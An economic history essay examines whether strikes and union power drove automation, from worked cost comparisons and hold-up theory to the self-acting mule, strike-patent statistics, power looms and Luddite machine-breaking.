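# Labor conflict as a driver of automation investment, from mechanized looms to language models

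## How a labor dispute could lead a firm to automate

Automation means using a machine or a program to do a task that a worker did before. A task is one distinct piece of work within a job, such as winding yarn or drafting a scene. Firms automate for many reasons, and one of the oldest explanations is labor conflict. When workers strike, organize or become hard to find, the employer buys a machine to replace them or pays someone to invent one. This view was common in England between about 1820 and 1860. In *The Direction of Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969) gathered the testimony and found that Karl Marx and Samuel Smiles, who agreed on little else, both believed that strikes led to new machines. The same explanation has since appeared in accounts of dock cranes, harvesters and factory robots, and in arguments about language models after Hollywood's writers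 and actors struck in 2023.

Invention creates a machine or method, and adoption is a firm's decision to buy and use it, often years later. A dispute could affect either one without the other. "Labor conflict" can loosely mean stoppages, the bargaining power of a union (which can be large in a plant where nobody has struck for decades), or labor scarcity, which is a shortage of workers at the going wage, with or without a dispute. Firms experience these quite differently. Conflict can also deter investment as well as attract it.

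### What the firm compares

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the worker for the same output. The worker's side of that comparison has more in it than the wage:

machine cost < market wage + bargained premium + (yearly chance of a stoppage × its cost)

If a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $56,000 a year, including its purchase price spread over its life, the firm keeps the worker.

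If workers become scarce and the market wage climbs to $58,000, the machine is $2,000 cheaper and the firm buys it, even without a labor dispute. The firm also buys it if the market wage stays at $50,000 but a union wins a premium of $8,000, because the total is again $58,000. The risk of a stoppage can have the same effect with no change in pay. If each year brings a 5 percent chance of a stoppage that would cost the firm $160,000, the expected loss is 0.05 × $160,000, or $8,000 a year, which again makes the machine cheaper.

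The three cases are designed to come out equal, to show that an outsider who sees only the new machine cannot tell which of them happened. Their effects also add up. A $3,000 premium or a 2 percent chance of that stoppage (an expected cost of $3,200) would not be enough on its own to make the firm replace the worker, but the two together would be.

In the scarcity case, though, a displaced worker can still earn $58,000 at another firm, while a displaced union worker loses the $8,000 premium. That premium is a worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. (Economists call its loss rent dissipation, and Giorgio Presidente has modeled the firm's motive formally.) The union can also give up part of the premium, a concession nobody can make in the scarcity case. If it gives up a little over $2,000, the worker costs less than the machine again and the firm doesn't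 buy it, but the possibility of automation has still lowered the workers' pay.

A machine saves the firm the cost of stoppages only if it removes the risk of them. If it replaces the welders but the loaders can still shut the plant, the firm has paid $56,000 to save $50,000.

The premium and the strike risk also can't always be added as if they were separate. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks described employers who grant a raise to avoid a strike. On his account, the firm pays the premium partly to prevent a stoppage, so charging it the full $8,000 twice would double-count some of the same threat. A count of strikes would also leave out much of unions' power. Hicks also noticed that an employer who can easily replace the workers with something else will resist a raise less, and that unions see the danger. British engineering unions of that period put more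 effort into restricting automatic machines than into controlling wages.

Recent models of AI still center on this comparison. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates a little more saves labor costs, pays a friction cost that rises as it automates more, and loses some revenue because automation shrinks total demand. With N equal firms in the market, the firm that automates bears only 1/N of the lost demand, so each firm automates more than would be best for the firms as a group.

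### When the machine needs its operators

Everything so far concerns labor-replacing capital, which is equipment that does a worker's task. Plenty of equipment is labor-complementing, meaning it needs workers to run it, and strong unions can discourage firms from investing in it.

Suppose that a new press returns $70,000 a year and costs $56,000, and that it is useless without its operators. The firm would clear $14,000 if it kept the whole return. But once the press is installed, the firm bears its cost whatever happens, and the operators can threaten to leave it idle. If they bargain for 30 percent of the return, or $21,000, the firm keeps $49,000 and loses $7,000. A firm that expects this does not buy the press, even if no strike ever occurs. This problem is called hold-up, in which workers use a firm's sunk investment to bargain for a share of its return. The operators lose too, because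 they would have shared in the return if the firm had bought the press.

Grout (1984) worked this out formally in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*. If contracts do not bind and the union has any power, the firm invests less than it would under binding contracts. It behaves as if capital cost more than its purchase price, by an amount that grows with union power and depends on the equipment's resale value. In the example, with no resale value, the firm acts as if the press cost $80,000 a year, because it needs a return of $80,000 to have $56,000 left after the operators take 30 percent. If the firm could always rent the press out for $28,000, the operators could bargain over only the other $42,000. They would get $12,600 and the firm would keep $57,400, so it would buy the press. Grout's result also implies that, past a certain level of power, the union too does worse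 without binding contracts than with them.

It is less clear how much of this happens in practice. In *Unions and investment in intangible capital*, a research review for IZA World of Labor, Gabriele Cardullo and Giovanni Sulis compare hold-up with the ordinary substitution of machines for expensive labor. They find that unions are associated with lower research spending in the United States, while results elsewhere are mixed. In Britain, the negative correlation disappears once researchers account for unions being rarer in young and high-tech companies, which do more research anyway.

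The evidence closest to the theory comes from a study that the two wrote with Maurizio Conti on manufacturing in 11 OECD countries between 1980 and 2000. Higher union coverage (the share of workers whose terms a union contract sets, members or not) went with lower investment in physical capital, and the effect was stronger in industries whose equipment is hard to resell. The difference between industries matters more than the overall effect because many things could make heavily unionized industries invest less, but hold-up in particular should reduce investment most where the firm cannot get its money back. The effect was also much weaker in countries that forbid strikes during a contract or impose arbitration, which also fits the theory.

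So a strong union might speed up one purchase and block another in the same building. Few machines are purely one type. A robot that replaces ten welders still needs a maintenance worker, who can also bargain with the firm.

### Where the machines come from

The firm in the example chooses between a worker and a machine that already exists. Hicks asked what leads people to invent such machines. He argued that a change in the relative prices of labor, capital and other inputs "is itself a spur to invention", aimed at using less of whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks divided induced inventions into two kinds. Some are profitable only at the new prices, such as a $56,000 machine designed after wages have reached $58,000. Others would have been profitable at the old prices too, had anyone known of them, such as a $45,000 machine found after higher wages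 prompted a search. Hicks thought the second kind was uncommon, and that it was the only kind of induced invention that could lower the real income of labor as a whole.

The economist W. E. G. Salter objected that a business wants lower total costs and does not care which ones fall. When wages rise, an idea that saves $5,000 of coal is still as welcome as one that saves $5,000 of labor, so by Salter's reasoning the business has no reason to search for labor-saving machines in particular.

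Rosenberg accepted this logic but argued that because firms always want lower costs, that desire explains little about what they look for or when. No firm can search in every direction, so something must direct it to one problem. Rosenberg called this a focusing device. It might be a technical bottleneck, as when Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinning could not keep pace, and inventors turned to spinning. It might be a war, as when the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates and German chemists perfected a way of fixing nitrogen. It might also be a strike, and the best-known case is the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that Manchester cotton manufacturers asked for while their spinners were on strike.

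William Fairbairn's riveting machine, patented in 1837, is a fairly clear example of a strike leading a firm to automate. Boilermakers struck at his Manchester works during a busy period. He argued with them without success, then set about doing the riveting by machine. By his account, two men and a boy could then fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had in a twelve-hour day.

Put those figures into the decision rule and the strike drops out of it. Unless the machine was fantastically expensive, it would have paid at any likely wage, with or without a stoppage to fear. This is Hicks's second kind of invention. The strike does not seem to have made the machine worth having; it made Fairbairn look for one. (The figures are an inventor's own, from a biography that appeared forty years after the patent, and deserve some discount. They would need an enormous one to change the conclusion.)

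Rosenberg also thought employers hated strikes out of proportion to the wages at stake, and wrote of the "great nuisance value" of strikes. In the example, an owner who hates the uncertainty might pay well over $8,000 a year to remove a risk that costs $8,000 on average.

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, found that whether scarce or expensive labor speeds up technology overall depends on how technology changes the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker. In his model, output is G(L, θ), where L is the amount of labor and θ the level of technology. If better technology lowers the marginal product of labor (∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0), the technology is "strongly labor saving", and scarcity encourages advances because a device that replaces workers is worth more when workers are few. If better technology raises it (∂²G/∂L∂θ > 0), the technology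 is "strongly labor complementary", and scarcity discourages advances because a device that makes each worker more productive is worth less when there are fewer workers to use it.

In most standard models of economic growth, technology complements labor. With the textbook Cobb-Douglas production function, it cannot be strongly labor saving. In models where machines take over tasks, technology tends to be more labor saving. These models apply the decision rule above to each task, so a machine does the task when the capital required costs less than the labor required. When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, machines take over more tasks.

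Under some further conditions, an imposed wage can have the same effect as labor scarcity. In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, a minimum wage a quarter above the market level cuts employment by nearly half and raises the technology index, which measures how far tasks have shifted from labor to capital, from 0.75 to 0.80. A union premium only roughly resembles a minimum wage, because the result assumes a competitive labor market and Acemoglu warns that things get more complicated outside one. Labor scarcity can also advance technology in one industry while holding it back in another. Acemoglu says that which effect dominates in a given time and place is "an open empirical question".

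Acemoglu's model resembles hold-up in that the effect on investment depends on whether the machine needs workers. In his model, labor scarcity reduces the return on a machine that complements labor, whereas under hold-up the machine still earns its return but the firm expects to lose part of it to the operators.

### Three traps in the evidence

Strikes and new machines do turn up together in the historical record, fairly often. That is weaker evidence than it looks.

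Machines can cause strikes. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) followed 2,470 Swedish parishes as the electricity grid spread in the early twentieth century. Industrial parishes might have got power sooner and had more strikes anyway, so the study focused on 192 parishes that got it because they lay between two large hydroelectric plants that the state wanted to link. Strikes there rose by about 11 percent after connection, with no sign of a difference beforehand. Electrification had strengthened workers' bargaining position, and they mostly used it to seek higher pay rather than to defend their jobs against electric motors. Strikes for higher pay rose by almost 10 percent, while strikes against pay cuts and layoffs rose by only about 3 percent, and strikes were most common in sectors that wanted more labor. In national totals, electrification and strikes would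 simply rise together, which could easily be misread as strikes leading firms to electrify.

For England, Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, avoid part of this problem by counting patents. They matched strike reports in *The Times* to patents by industry and year from 1790 to 1849. Each additional report was associated with 1.2 percent more patents in the same industry, and 2.3 percent more in textiles. They point out that workers who struck against machinery did so when it reached the workshop, typically long after it was patented. In their data, patents rise with strikes and not before them. This is decent evidence against reverse causation for invention, but not for adoption, because a strike and a new machine can arrive in the same month whichever caused the other.

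A boom can also produce both strikes and investment in machines. Hicks explained why unions are strongest in good times: members can afford their dues, the strike fund is full, and an employer making large profits loses more from every idle day. The same boom gives the employer the money and the motive to buy machines, and gives inventors a market. Strikes and patents could then rise together without one causing the other. Because strikes in their period may well have followed the business cycle, Aurich and Dittmar control for current and past output and wages in each industry, and the relationship between strikes and patents barely changes. This answers the simple version of the objection but may not answer all of it, because in Hicks's account expected profit drives both the strike and the investment, and expectations can rise before output does.

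Strikes that led to a successful machine are more likely to be remembered. Rosenberg's examples start from such a machine and look back to the dispute behind it. A strike that ended with everybody returning to the old tools gave Smiles nothing to write about. Rosenberg acknowledged that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". Aurich and Dittmar have more than 500 strike reports, and they list three examples of strikes that led directly to patents, for the mule, a wool-combing machine and Fairbairn's riveter. These are illustrations rather than a full count, so they don't show how often strikes led to patents, but the same few machines do keep reappearing in this literature.

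Hicks suspected something similar about inventions in general. Labor-saving inventions cause more social friction, so their apparent predominance might be partly an "optical illusion", though Hicks doubted that this was the whole explanation. Counting strikes from a newspaper partly corrects for this bias, because the count includes disputes that were not followed by a new machine. But *The Times* printed what interested its readers, and some strikes too small or too far from London to interest them appeared only in provincial papers or in no paper.

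## The spinners' strikes and the self-acting mule

Almost everyone who argues that strikes lead to automation cites the self-acting mule. The ordinary mule, which Samuel Crompton built in 1779, spun cotton on many spindles at once. By the early 1820s, steam or water power did about half of the work and a man did the rest.

The spindles stood on a wheeled carriage. As the carriage rolled about five feet away from the frame, it stretched the loose cotton fed out by rollers, and the spindles twisted the cotton into yarn. The engine drove all of this, and then the spinner took over. He turned the spindles backward for a moment to free the yarn coiled at their tips, lowered a wire across the threads to guide them, and pushed the carriage back while turning a wheel that wound the new yarn onto the spindles. Winding was the hard part because each turn of a spindle took in more yarn as the yarn built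 up. He had to keep adjusting the wheel to match the carriage and moving the wire so that the yarn built up in the right shape. A mistake could snap or tangle several hundred threads at once.

Learning to spin on a mule took years, which a boy spent as a piecer, joining broken threads for a spinner who usually hired and paid him, so an owner could not quickly train replacements. Spinning also came between carding and weaving. When spinners struck, the carders who prepared the cotton had nowhere to send it and the weavers soon ran out of yarn, so a few dozen men could idle several hundred people.

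Spinners around Hyde and Stalybridge, east of Manchester, struck in 1824 and 1825, soon after Parliament legalized unions. Several mill owners asked Richard Roberts, a Manchester machine maker who knew little about spinning, to build a mule that needed no spinner. Samuel Smiles wrote that Roberts refused at first. In 1825 Roberts patented a design that freed, guided and wound the yarn by power. The winding still gave trouble, which he fixed in a second patent in 1830 with a quadrant, a toothed arm that swung through a quarter circle and changed the speed of the spindles as the yarn built up. A worker still had to watch the machine, keep it adjusted and mend threads.

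Rising wages probably did not prompt the owners to approach Roberts. Aurich and Dittmar plot spinners' weekly pay and find no increase before the invention. But pay was already high. One owner near Stockport told factory commissioners that self-acting mules would save £50 a week by replacing nearly forty men paid about 25 shillings each. His calculation did not include strikes. Some of that 25 shillings was presumably worker rent, since the spinners had organized for decades, but nobody can say how much.

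James Wheeler wrote in his 1836 history of Manchester that inventors had already worked on the problem for 24 years, most eagerly when owners faced a strike or the threat of one. So the strike seems to have focused inventors' efforts on a machine that owners already wanted.

### The lesson that Ure and Marx drew

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the factories and wrote in their defense, told the story of the self-acting mule in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). He concluded that once capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility." He gave similar accounts of machines for printing calico and for dressing warps, the lengthwise threads in a loom, and he blamed the workers' own conduct for the introduction of all three machines.

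In *Capital Volume One*, Marx quoted these passages at length and accepted the facts in them. He thought one could write a history of inventions made since 1830 solely as weapons against workers' revolts, and he put the self-acting mule first among them. He also cited the engineer James Nasmyth, who improved his machinery after the engineers' strikes of 1851, cut the number of adult men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and reported a considerable increase in profits.

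Marx got a good part of his evidence from Ure, so the agreement of these two opposed writers is not strong evidence. Ure also wanted readers to believe that strikes hurt the strikers. So did Edward Tufnell, whose 1834 tract against trade unions is the source for the claim that a strike produced the wool-combing machine. Tufnell wrote that the machine had "wholly superseded" the hand combers, but thousands of them were still at work in Bradford in the 1840s.

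Marx also accused Ure of contradicting himself. Ure scolded the workers for speeding up the development of machinery by striking, yet a few pages earlier he had written that the factory system would have developed even faster without their disputes. The two claims can both be true, because the same strike can prompt an owner to seek a machine from an inventor and leave the owner too short of money, or too wary of the workers, to install it.

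Tine Bruland's *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* (1982) revisits this subject through the mule, calico printing and wool combing. In each case, well-organized craftsmen controlled one step that the rest of production depended on, and Bruland argued that employers turned to machines to break that control. Calico printers had pressed patterns onto cloth by hand with carved blocks. In 1783 Thomas Bell patented a machine that printed from engraved cylinders, but the case is partly about adoption, because journeymen and employers were still fighting over the trade decades later. All three cases, like Rosenberg's, involve machines that succeeded.

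### What became of the spinners

The self-acting mule at first spread too slowly to have the effect Ure expected, which was that mills would dismiss most of the men and keep the youths and children. By a contemporary count, about sixty mills used it at the end of 1834, with 300,000 to 400,000 spindles, a few percent of the country's total. In 1839 the Privy Council extended Roberts's first patent by seven years because it had earned so little. The early machines suited coarse yarn, and hand spinners continued to spin fine yarn for decades. Marx quotes a factory inspectors' report from the 1860s in which the use of "some self-acting processes" at a fine-spinning mill in Manchester was still notable enough to mention.

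The threat of replacement by the self-acting mule may have slowed the machine's adoption. In Aurich and Dittmar's wage series, pay for work on the hand mule fell after the self-acting mule arrived, which gave owners less reason to replace hand spinners. This is the concession described earlier, though these spinners probably did not make it willingly.

In *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979), William Lazonick explained why Ure was wrong about the men. The new mule still needed somebody to keep it adjusted and to recruit, supervise and pay the piecers. In Lancashire this was still an adult man, now called a minder, and owners found it convenient to leave the supervision to him. The machine had taken over the difficult winding, but the minder kept his authority over the piecers, and the union could defend his position on that basis.

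Owners tried to undermine this arrangement, and so did piecers, who did much of the work for far less pay. Both failed, according to Lazonick (1981), in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique*. The paper's figures imply that in the 1890s a minder in Oldham still earned about twice as much as his senior piecer. In 1889 the spinners' union reported that a few years earlier most of its disputes had concerned old machinery, on which men paid by the piece earned less. Owners in the 1820s had wanted to be free of the spinners' union, but by this time their successors were bargaining with one of the strongest unions in Britain.

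### Counting strikes and patents

The count of strike reports and patents by Aurich and Dittmar covers 21 industries over 60 years, which gives 1,260 combinations of industry and year. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected patents) = effect per strike report × number of reports + industry effect + year effect

The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as textiles and pottery. The year effect removes anything that hit all industries at once, such as a financial panic. With both removed, an industry still had unusually many patents in the years when *The Times* printed unusually many reports of its strikes. The difference was the 1.2 percent per report already mentioned, or 2.3 percent in textiles. These percentages compound, so at 4 percent per report, ten more reports would go with about 49 percent more patents.

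The more ambitious part of the study concerns the legalization of unions. Until 1824 the Combination Acts and the law of conspiracy made unions criminal, though many existed. That year a few free-market members of Parliament got the acts repealed, almost unnoticed by the newspapers. Their ally Francis Place, the main architect of the repeal, believed unions would dissolve once they were legal because only oppression held them together. The prime minister later said he had not known what was in the bill and would have opposed it. A surge of strikes followed the repeal, and in 1825 Parliament took back some of the new freedom but left unions legal.

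This is useful to economists because Parliament does not seem to have been responding to developments in textile technology, and because the effect was the opposite of what it intended. The draft estimates how the link between strikes and patents changed, first by comparing all years within an industry and then by comparing only those in the same decade. The table gives the number of extra patents associated with one more strike report, calculated by adding the draft's coefficients.

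| | Before legalization | After legalization |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles, comparing all years | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Other industries, comparing all years | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Textiles, comparing years within a decade | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Other industries, comparing years within a decade | 4.5% | 0.5% |

(The draft's text gives 0.6 percent for other industries after legalization, but the coefficients add up to 1.1.)

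The draft's introduction reports a "differential" increase of 7.6 percent in textiles. This is the change in the effect of a strike report in textiles after legalization minus the change elsewhere, though it is easy to misread as the effect of one report. The main estimates of the differential are 5.0 and 6.0 percent, and the versions that control for wages give 7.8 to 9.0. In the within-decade comparison, the effect rose by 2 percentage points in textiles and fell by 4 elsewhere. Two-thirds of the differential therefore comes from strikes mattering less outside textiles, and it is hard to see why legal unions would have caused that. The total effect in textiles after 1824 is a better number to remember because it stays between about 3.5 and 4.2 percent in all of these versions.

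The result holds after controlling for output, with data on seven industries that produced 90 percent of industrial value added, and for wages, with data on only four. Four industries are few for a statistical test, because the standard errors allow for related errors within each industry, and that method needs many more industries to be reliable. Wages also had their own effect: in one version, wages 1 percent higher in the previous year went with about 1.3 percent more patents, as induced innovation would predict. Aurich and Dittmar found no clear effect of labor conflict on investment, so the result is about invention and does not show that mills bought more machines.

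### Whether the counts can be trusted

*The Times* reprinted strike news from provincial papers, and a long dispute could produce many articles. The count therefore measures news coverage of strikes more than the number of strikes. Aurich and Dittmar acknowledge this and argue that missed strikes would, if anything, make their estimates too low. That is right if the paper missed strikes roughly at random. But if editors printed more about textile disputes when the textile business was in the news, the estimates would be too high, because inventors would also be paying attention to textiles in those years. The output controls help with this, and so does a version of the test that records only whether an industry had any strike reports in a year, which gives a similar result.

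Strike counts also miss the power of unions that seldom strike, as Hicks's account implied. Contemporaries knew that workers could be reluctant to strike. *Lines of Conflict*, a study of London labor disputes between 1790 and 1870, quotes Place telling Parliament in 1824 that "workmen dread a strike."

Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention. Crompton never patented the mule. Historians knew the patent system only through successful applications until *Success and failure in England’s patent system* (Billington and Lane, 2026) documented 722 failed applications from 1783 to 1834. If applicants in a strike-hit industry found it easier to get a patent, a count of granted patents would exaggerate how much strikes encouraged invention.

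A bigger worry is that many other things changed around 1824. Leaving out 1824 and 1825 makes little difference to the results, so the boom and strike wave of those years cannot be the whole explanation. Longer-lasting changes are harder to rule out. Bottomley (2016), in *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, describes a common view that English courts routinely ignored patent rights until about 1830. If judges did become friendlier to patent holders then, patents gained value soon after unions became legal. The year effects would absorb this if it helped every industry equally, but not if it helped textiles most.

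Changes in trade law may matter more. In 1824 Parliament also let skilled artisans emigrate, on the advice of the same committee that had examined the Combination Acts, and from 1825 the government licensed some exports of machinery. Aurich and Dittmar find that machine makers' share of textile patents rose sharply after unions were legalized, which they interpret as inventors responding to stronger unions. But a growing export market for machines would have produced the same pattern. Exports would not explain why patents rose in years with more strikes, but they could explain some of the general rise in textile patents after 1824.

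The work is also unfinished. The 2023 text is a preliminary draft, and a DIW Berlin seminar notice, *Labor Market Conflict and Technical Change* (2026), lists Dittmar as presenting the work in May 2026 under a new subtitle about the legalization of unions.

### Which inventions followed strikes

To check whether strikes produced a rush of bad patents, Aurich and Dittmar sorted patents with an index based on how often later reference works mentioned them. In textiles after 1824, each additional strike report was associated with 2.5 percent more patents in the bottom half of the index, 5.2 percent more in the top half and 4.9 percent more in the top quarter. In the top 5 percent, the estimate was 2.1 percent fewer patents, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

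The simplest explanation for finding no link between strikes and the top 5 percent of patents is that this group is small, so a real effect could be lost in the noise. The study also mostly compares strikes and patents in the same year, and major inventions usually take longer. Roberts patented a first version within months but needed another five years to get the winding right. The best inventions may also depend on knowledge and luck that employers cannot obtain on demand during a strike. The self-acting mule, the best-known example, surely belongs among the top few percent of textile patents, where there is no statistical link to strikes. It is therefore a poor guide to the average case, which looks more like a useful improvement to an existing machine.

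The draft's evidence on which jobs the patents concerned is suggestive but harder to interpret. Aurich and Dittmar matched 1,663 patents to 38 textile jobs. Workers in 13 of the jobs had a union or friendly society (a mutual insurance club that often served as a union) before 1824, and those in the other 25 had neither. Patents for the two groups followed similar trends until 1824. Afterward patents for the non-union jobs grew faster, and by the 1830s the gap was statistically clear. The gap was also wider in years with more strikes, by roughly four patents for every ten additional strike reports, though this estimate is only marginally significant.

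Few patents of the period indicate whether a machine would replace the people who did a job or give them more to do. If these machines replaced people, inventors were replacing the workers who caused employers the least trouble. The draft argues instead that inventors were designing machines for unorganized workers to run, so that employers could do without the organized ones. Its wage evidence supports this. After 1824, pay in the cotton jobs that had been well paid fell by more than 25 percent relative to the others. Jobs that first appear in the records after 1824 paid about 10 shillings a week, compared with about 20 for older jobs. In Yorkshire in 1833, larger mills employed a higher share of women and girls, and a mill twice the size paid girls about 2.5 percent more, with no such difference for boys or men. The wage records don't include how many people held each job, so they can't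 show how much work moved from organized to unorganized workers.

The mule does not fit this pattern especially well, since it was aimed at one of the best-organized jobs in the industry. However, Aurich and Dittmar report that strikes in a particular job were associated with more patents for that job, especially after legalization, which is much closer to Roberts's case.

### High wages and the earlier spinning machines

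The best-known alternative explanation, Robert Allen's, does not depend on strikes. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argued that labor in eighteenth-century Britain was expensive compared with capital and fuel, so machines were profitable there that would not have been elsewhere. His central example is the spinning jenny of the 1760s, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. He estimated that a jenny earned its buyer about 38 percent a year in England and about 2.5 percent in France. The machine was the same in both countries, so the difference came from the cost of the labor it saved.

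Critics have challenged Allen's argument about wages. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider gathered new records of hand spinners' earnings. They found that the spinners, mostly women working at home, had low pay that was not rising before the jenny appeared. Judy Stephenson questioned whether Allen's figures for London building workers reflected their take-home pay, because the figures came from what contractors charged customers. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda accepted that British workers earned more than French ones but argued that the British also produced more. If a British spinner earned a quarter more than a French one and spun a quarter more yarn, a machine would save no more in wages per pound of yarn in Britain than in France.

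Allen has replied to Stephenson and to Humphries and Schneider, and the debate continues. On spinning, much depends on how much a woman could spin in a full day, because many surviving records show pay for work she fitted around other things. The new records seem to have weakened the claim that rising wages prompted the jenny. They do less to weaken the broader claim that labor was expensive relative to capital in Britain, since cheap capital could also have made the jenny profitable.

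None of this bears directly on Roberts's self-acting mule, which came sixty years later. The jenny replaced scattered women who had almost no means of striking together, so union power can hardly explain it, whatever their wages were. The self-acting mule was aimed at well-paid men who had proved that they could close a mill. If Allen is right, high pay made both machines more attractive, but the mule spinners' pay was partly a result of their bargaining power, so comparing wages between countries cannot separate the effect of pay from that of bargaining power.

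*Fighting for Growth*, a study of labor scarcity in industrializing England, avoids the dispute over wages by measuring the shortage of workers directly. Employers adopted more labor-saving machines where the armed forces recruited heavily. The effect also appears in places that lost more men to the navy because warships could reach them easily, a reason unrelated to local industry. The same shortages were only weakly associated with the adoption of machines that did not save labor.

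## Power looms, threshing machines and machine-breaking

Hand weavers were in nearly the opposite position to mule spinners. Most worked at home, plain weaving took weeks to learn instead of years, and a merchant who faced a strike in one village could often send his yarn to another. Machines replaced hand weavers too, but the process took more than half a century.

### Why the power loom spread slowly

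To weave cloth, a weaver raises some of the lengthwise threads, called the warp, to open a gap, passes a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread through it, and beats that thread tight against the finished cloth. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a loom in 1785 that did these steps by power, but did them badly. It snapped threads, and someone had to keep stopping it to brush paste onto the next stretch of warp to strengthen the threads. Around 1803 William Radcliffe's workshop in Stockport developed a machine that pasted the whole warp beforehand, so a power loom could run for longer. Richard Roberts, who later invented the self-acting mule, patented a sturdier iron loom in 1822.

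The loom counts up to 1833 come from Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton trade, and the 1850 count comes from factory inspectors. The pay figures are rough because earnings varied with the cloth and the weaver.

| | Power looms in Britain | Hand weaver's weekly pay in Bolton |
|---|---|---|
| 1790s | Very few | 33 shillings (1795) |
| 1800s | No reliable count | About 25 shillings (1800) |
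| 1810s | 2,400 (1813) | 14 shillings (1815) |
| 1820s | 14,150 (1820); 55,500 (1829) | About 9 shillings (1820) |
| 1830s | 100,000 (1833) | About 5.5 shillings (1829–34) |
| 1850 | About 250,000 | Few hand weavers left |

More than half of the fall in hand weavers' pay came before 1815, when there were too few power looms to have caused it. Too many people had taken up an easily learned trade while it paid well, and after the war, discharged soldiers and Irish migrants joined them.

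Hand weavers' low pay gave mill owners a good reason to delay buying power looms. By Baines's figures, a good hand weaver made two pieces of shirting a week in 1823, while a teenager tending two power looms made seven. To save money, an owner therefore had to run the two looms for less than the pay of three and a half hand weavers, which was 49 shillings a week at 1815 rates but only 19 shillings at the rates of about 1830. That amount had to cover the teenager's wages and the cost of the looms, the engine and the building.

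Hand weavers also bore much of the risk of a slump. A merchant who gave out yarn had little money tied up in looms, so when trade fell he gave out less yarn and the weavers went hungry. A power-loom mill owner still had to pay for his mill. Some firms used power looms for their steady orders and gave the rest to hand weavers.

The table also shows that power looms spread fastest when hand weavers were cheapest, which is a problem for the idea that cheap labor kept the machine out. The likely explanation is that the loom improved faster than pay fell. By 1833, according to Baines, one weaver with a young assistant could run four looms and make 18 pieces a week, as much as nine hand weavers. Nine hand weavers at 5.5 shillings each cost about 49 shillings, so the improvements had restored all the savings lost to falling pay.

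*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) describes a "threshold of profit" that new machines usually cross late, and later still when they require a lot of capital. Hobsbawm thought most owners bought machines to avoid being bankrupted by a competitor who already had them, and that many would have preferred that nobody had them. The merchants and woollen manufacturers of Rossendale, in Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before the weavers smashed any.

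### Wrecking as a way to bargain

Hobsbawm mainly argued that historians had failed to distinguish two kinds of machine-breaking. Some workers attacked a machine because it threatened their jobs. Others had no objection to the machine and attacked it because it belonged to an employer who had cut their pay. Hobsbawm called this second kind "collective bargaining by riot". In one example of it, Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizable raise.

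The Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began in the Nottinghamshire hosiery trade, where people had used knitting frames for about two centuries. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes how knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops early in 1811, removed the jack-wires from the frames, and left them in local churches as leverage. They wanted better rates, payment in cash, and an end to hiring untrained workers and making shoddy goods on wide frames. When the employers refused, a crowd destroyed about 60 frames in one night. That November, attackers at nearby Bulwell broke a hosier's wide frames but left the standard ones alone.

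A strike would have been safer, but it was hard to organize among people scattered across dozens of villages. In an 1814 letter quoted by Hobsbawm, the town clerk of Nottingham explained how knitters chose between striking and breaking frames. They were striking against one firm because most of its workers owned their frames and could stop work. Most other firms rented frames to their workers, which gave the firms control over them, and the clerk thought breaking those frames was probably the most effective way to put pressure on the firms.

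In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machine itself. Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, were skilled and well organized, and the shearing frame did their job. They started breaking frames near Huddersfield in February 1812. Griffin writes that within two weeks of the attacks reaching Leeds, most frames outside the largest mills had been destroyed by croppers or put out of use by their owners. In April armed guards drove off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and croppers later murdered another mill owner. Luddites in Lancashire attacked power looms, but machine-breaking there is hard to separate from food riots and radical politics.

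The government deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

The two kinds of wrecking should affect investment differently. A hosier who paid the agreed rates had little to fear for his old frames, so the threat mostly raised the cost of cutting pay, though, like hold-up, it also gave him one more reason not to own much equipment. A mill owner with shearing frames could remove the threat only by giving up the machines. When a firm compares a machine with a worker, this kind of threat raises the machine's cost by the yearly chance of an attack multiplied by the loss. If the machine costs $56,000 and the worker $58,000, a 5 percent chance of losing $50,000 raises the machine's cost to $58,500, and the firm keeps the worker.

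### How long violence delayed the machines

Violence seems to have delayed the adoption of some machines by a few years, occasionally by a decade or more. Griffin reports that protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 prevented the wide use of spinning jennies there until the late 1780s. In Wiltshire, shearmen burned mills and barns in 1802 to stop the use of shearing frames and gig mills, which raised the nap of the cloth. Apart from a few determined owners, clothiers in the area adopted neither machine for several years. Petitioners claimed in 1816 that Trowbridge had had none of these machines during the war but was getting more every day.

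Resistance to a machine depended on how much workers relied on the job it replaced. Scribbling engines, which combed out wool for spinning, met some early opposition in Yorkshire but were then generally accepted, because journeymen there did scribbling as one of several jobs in a small workshop. In the west of England, specialist workers fought the same machine for much longer because scribbling was their whole livelihood.

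Machine-breaking delayed mechanization only briefly where owners were determined and had soldiers to protect them. According to figures quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and the number of mechanical shears rose from 100 to 1,462. The Luddite attacks came in the middle of that period.

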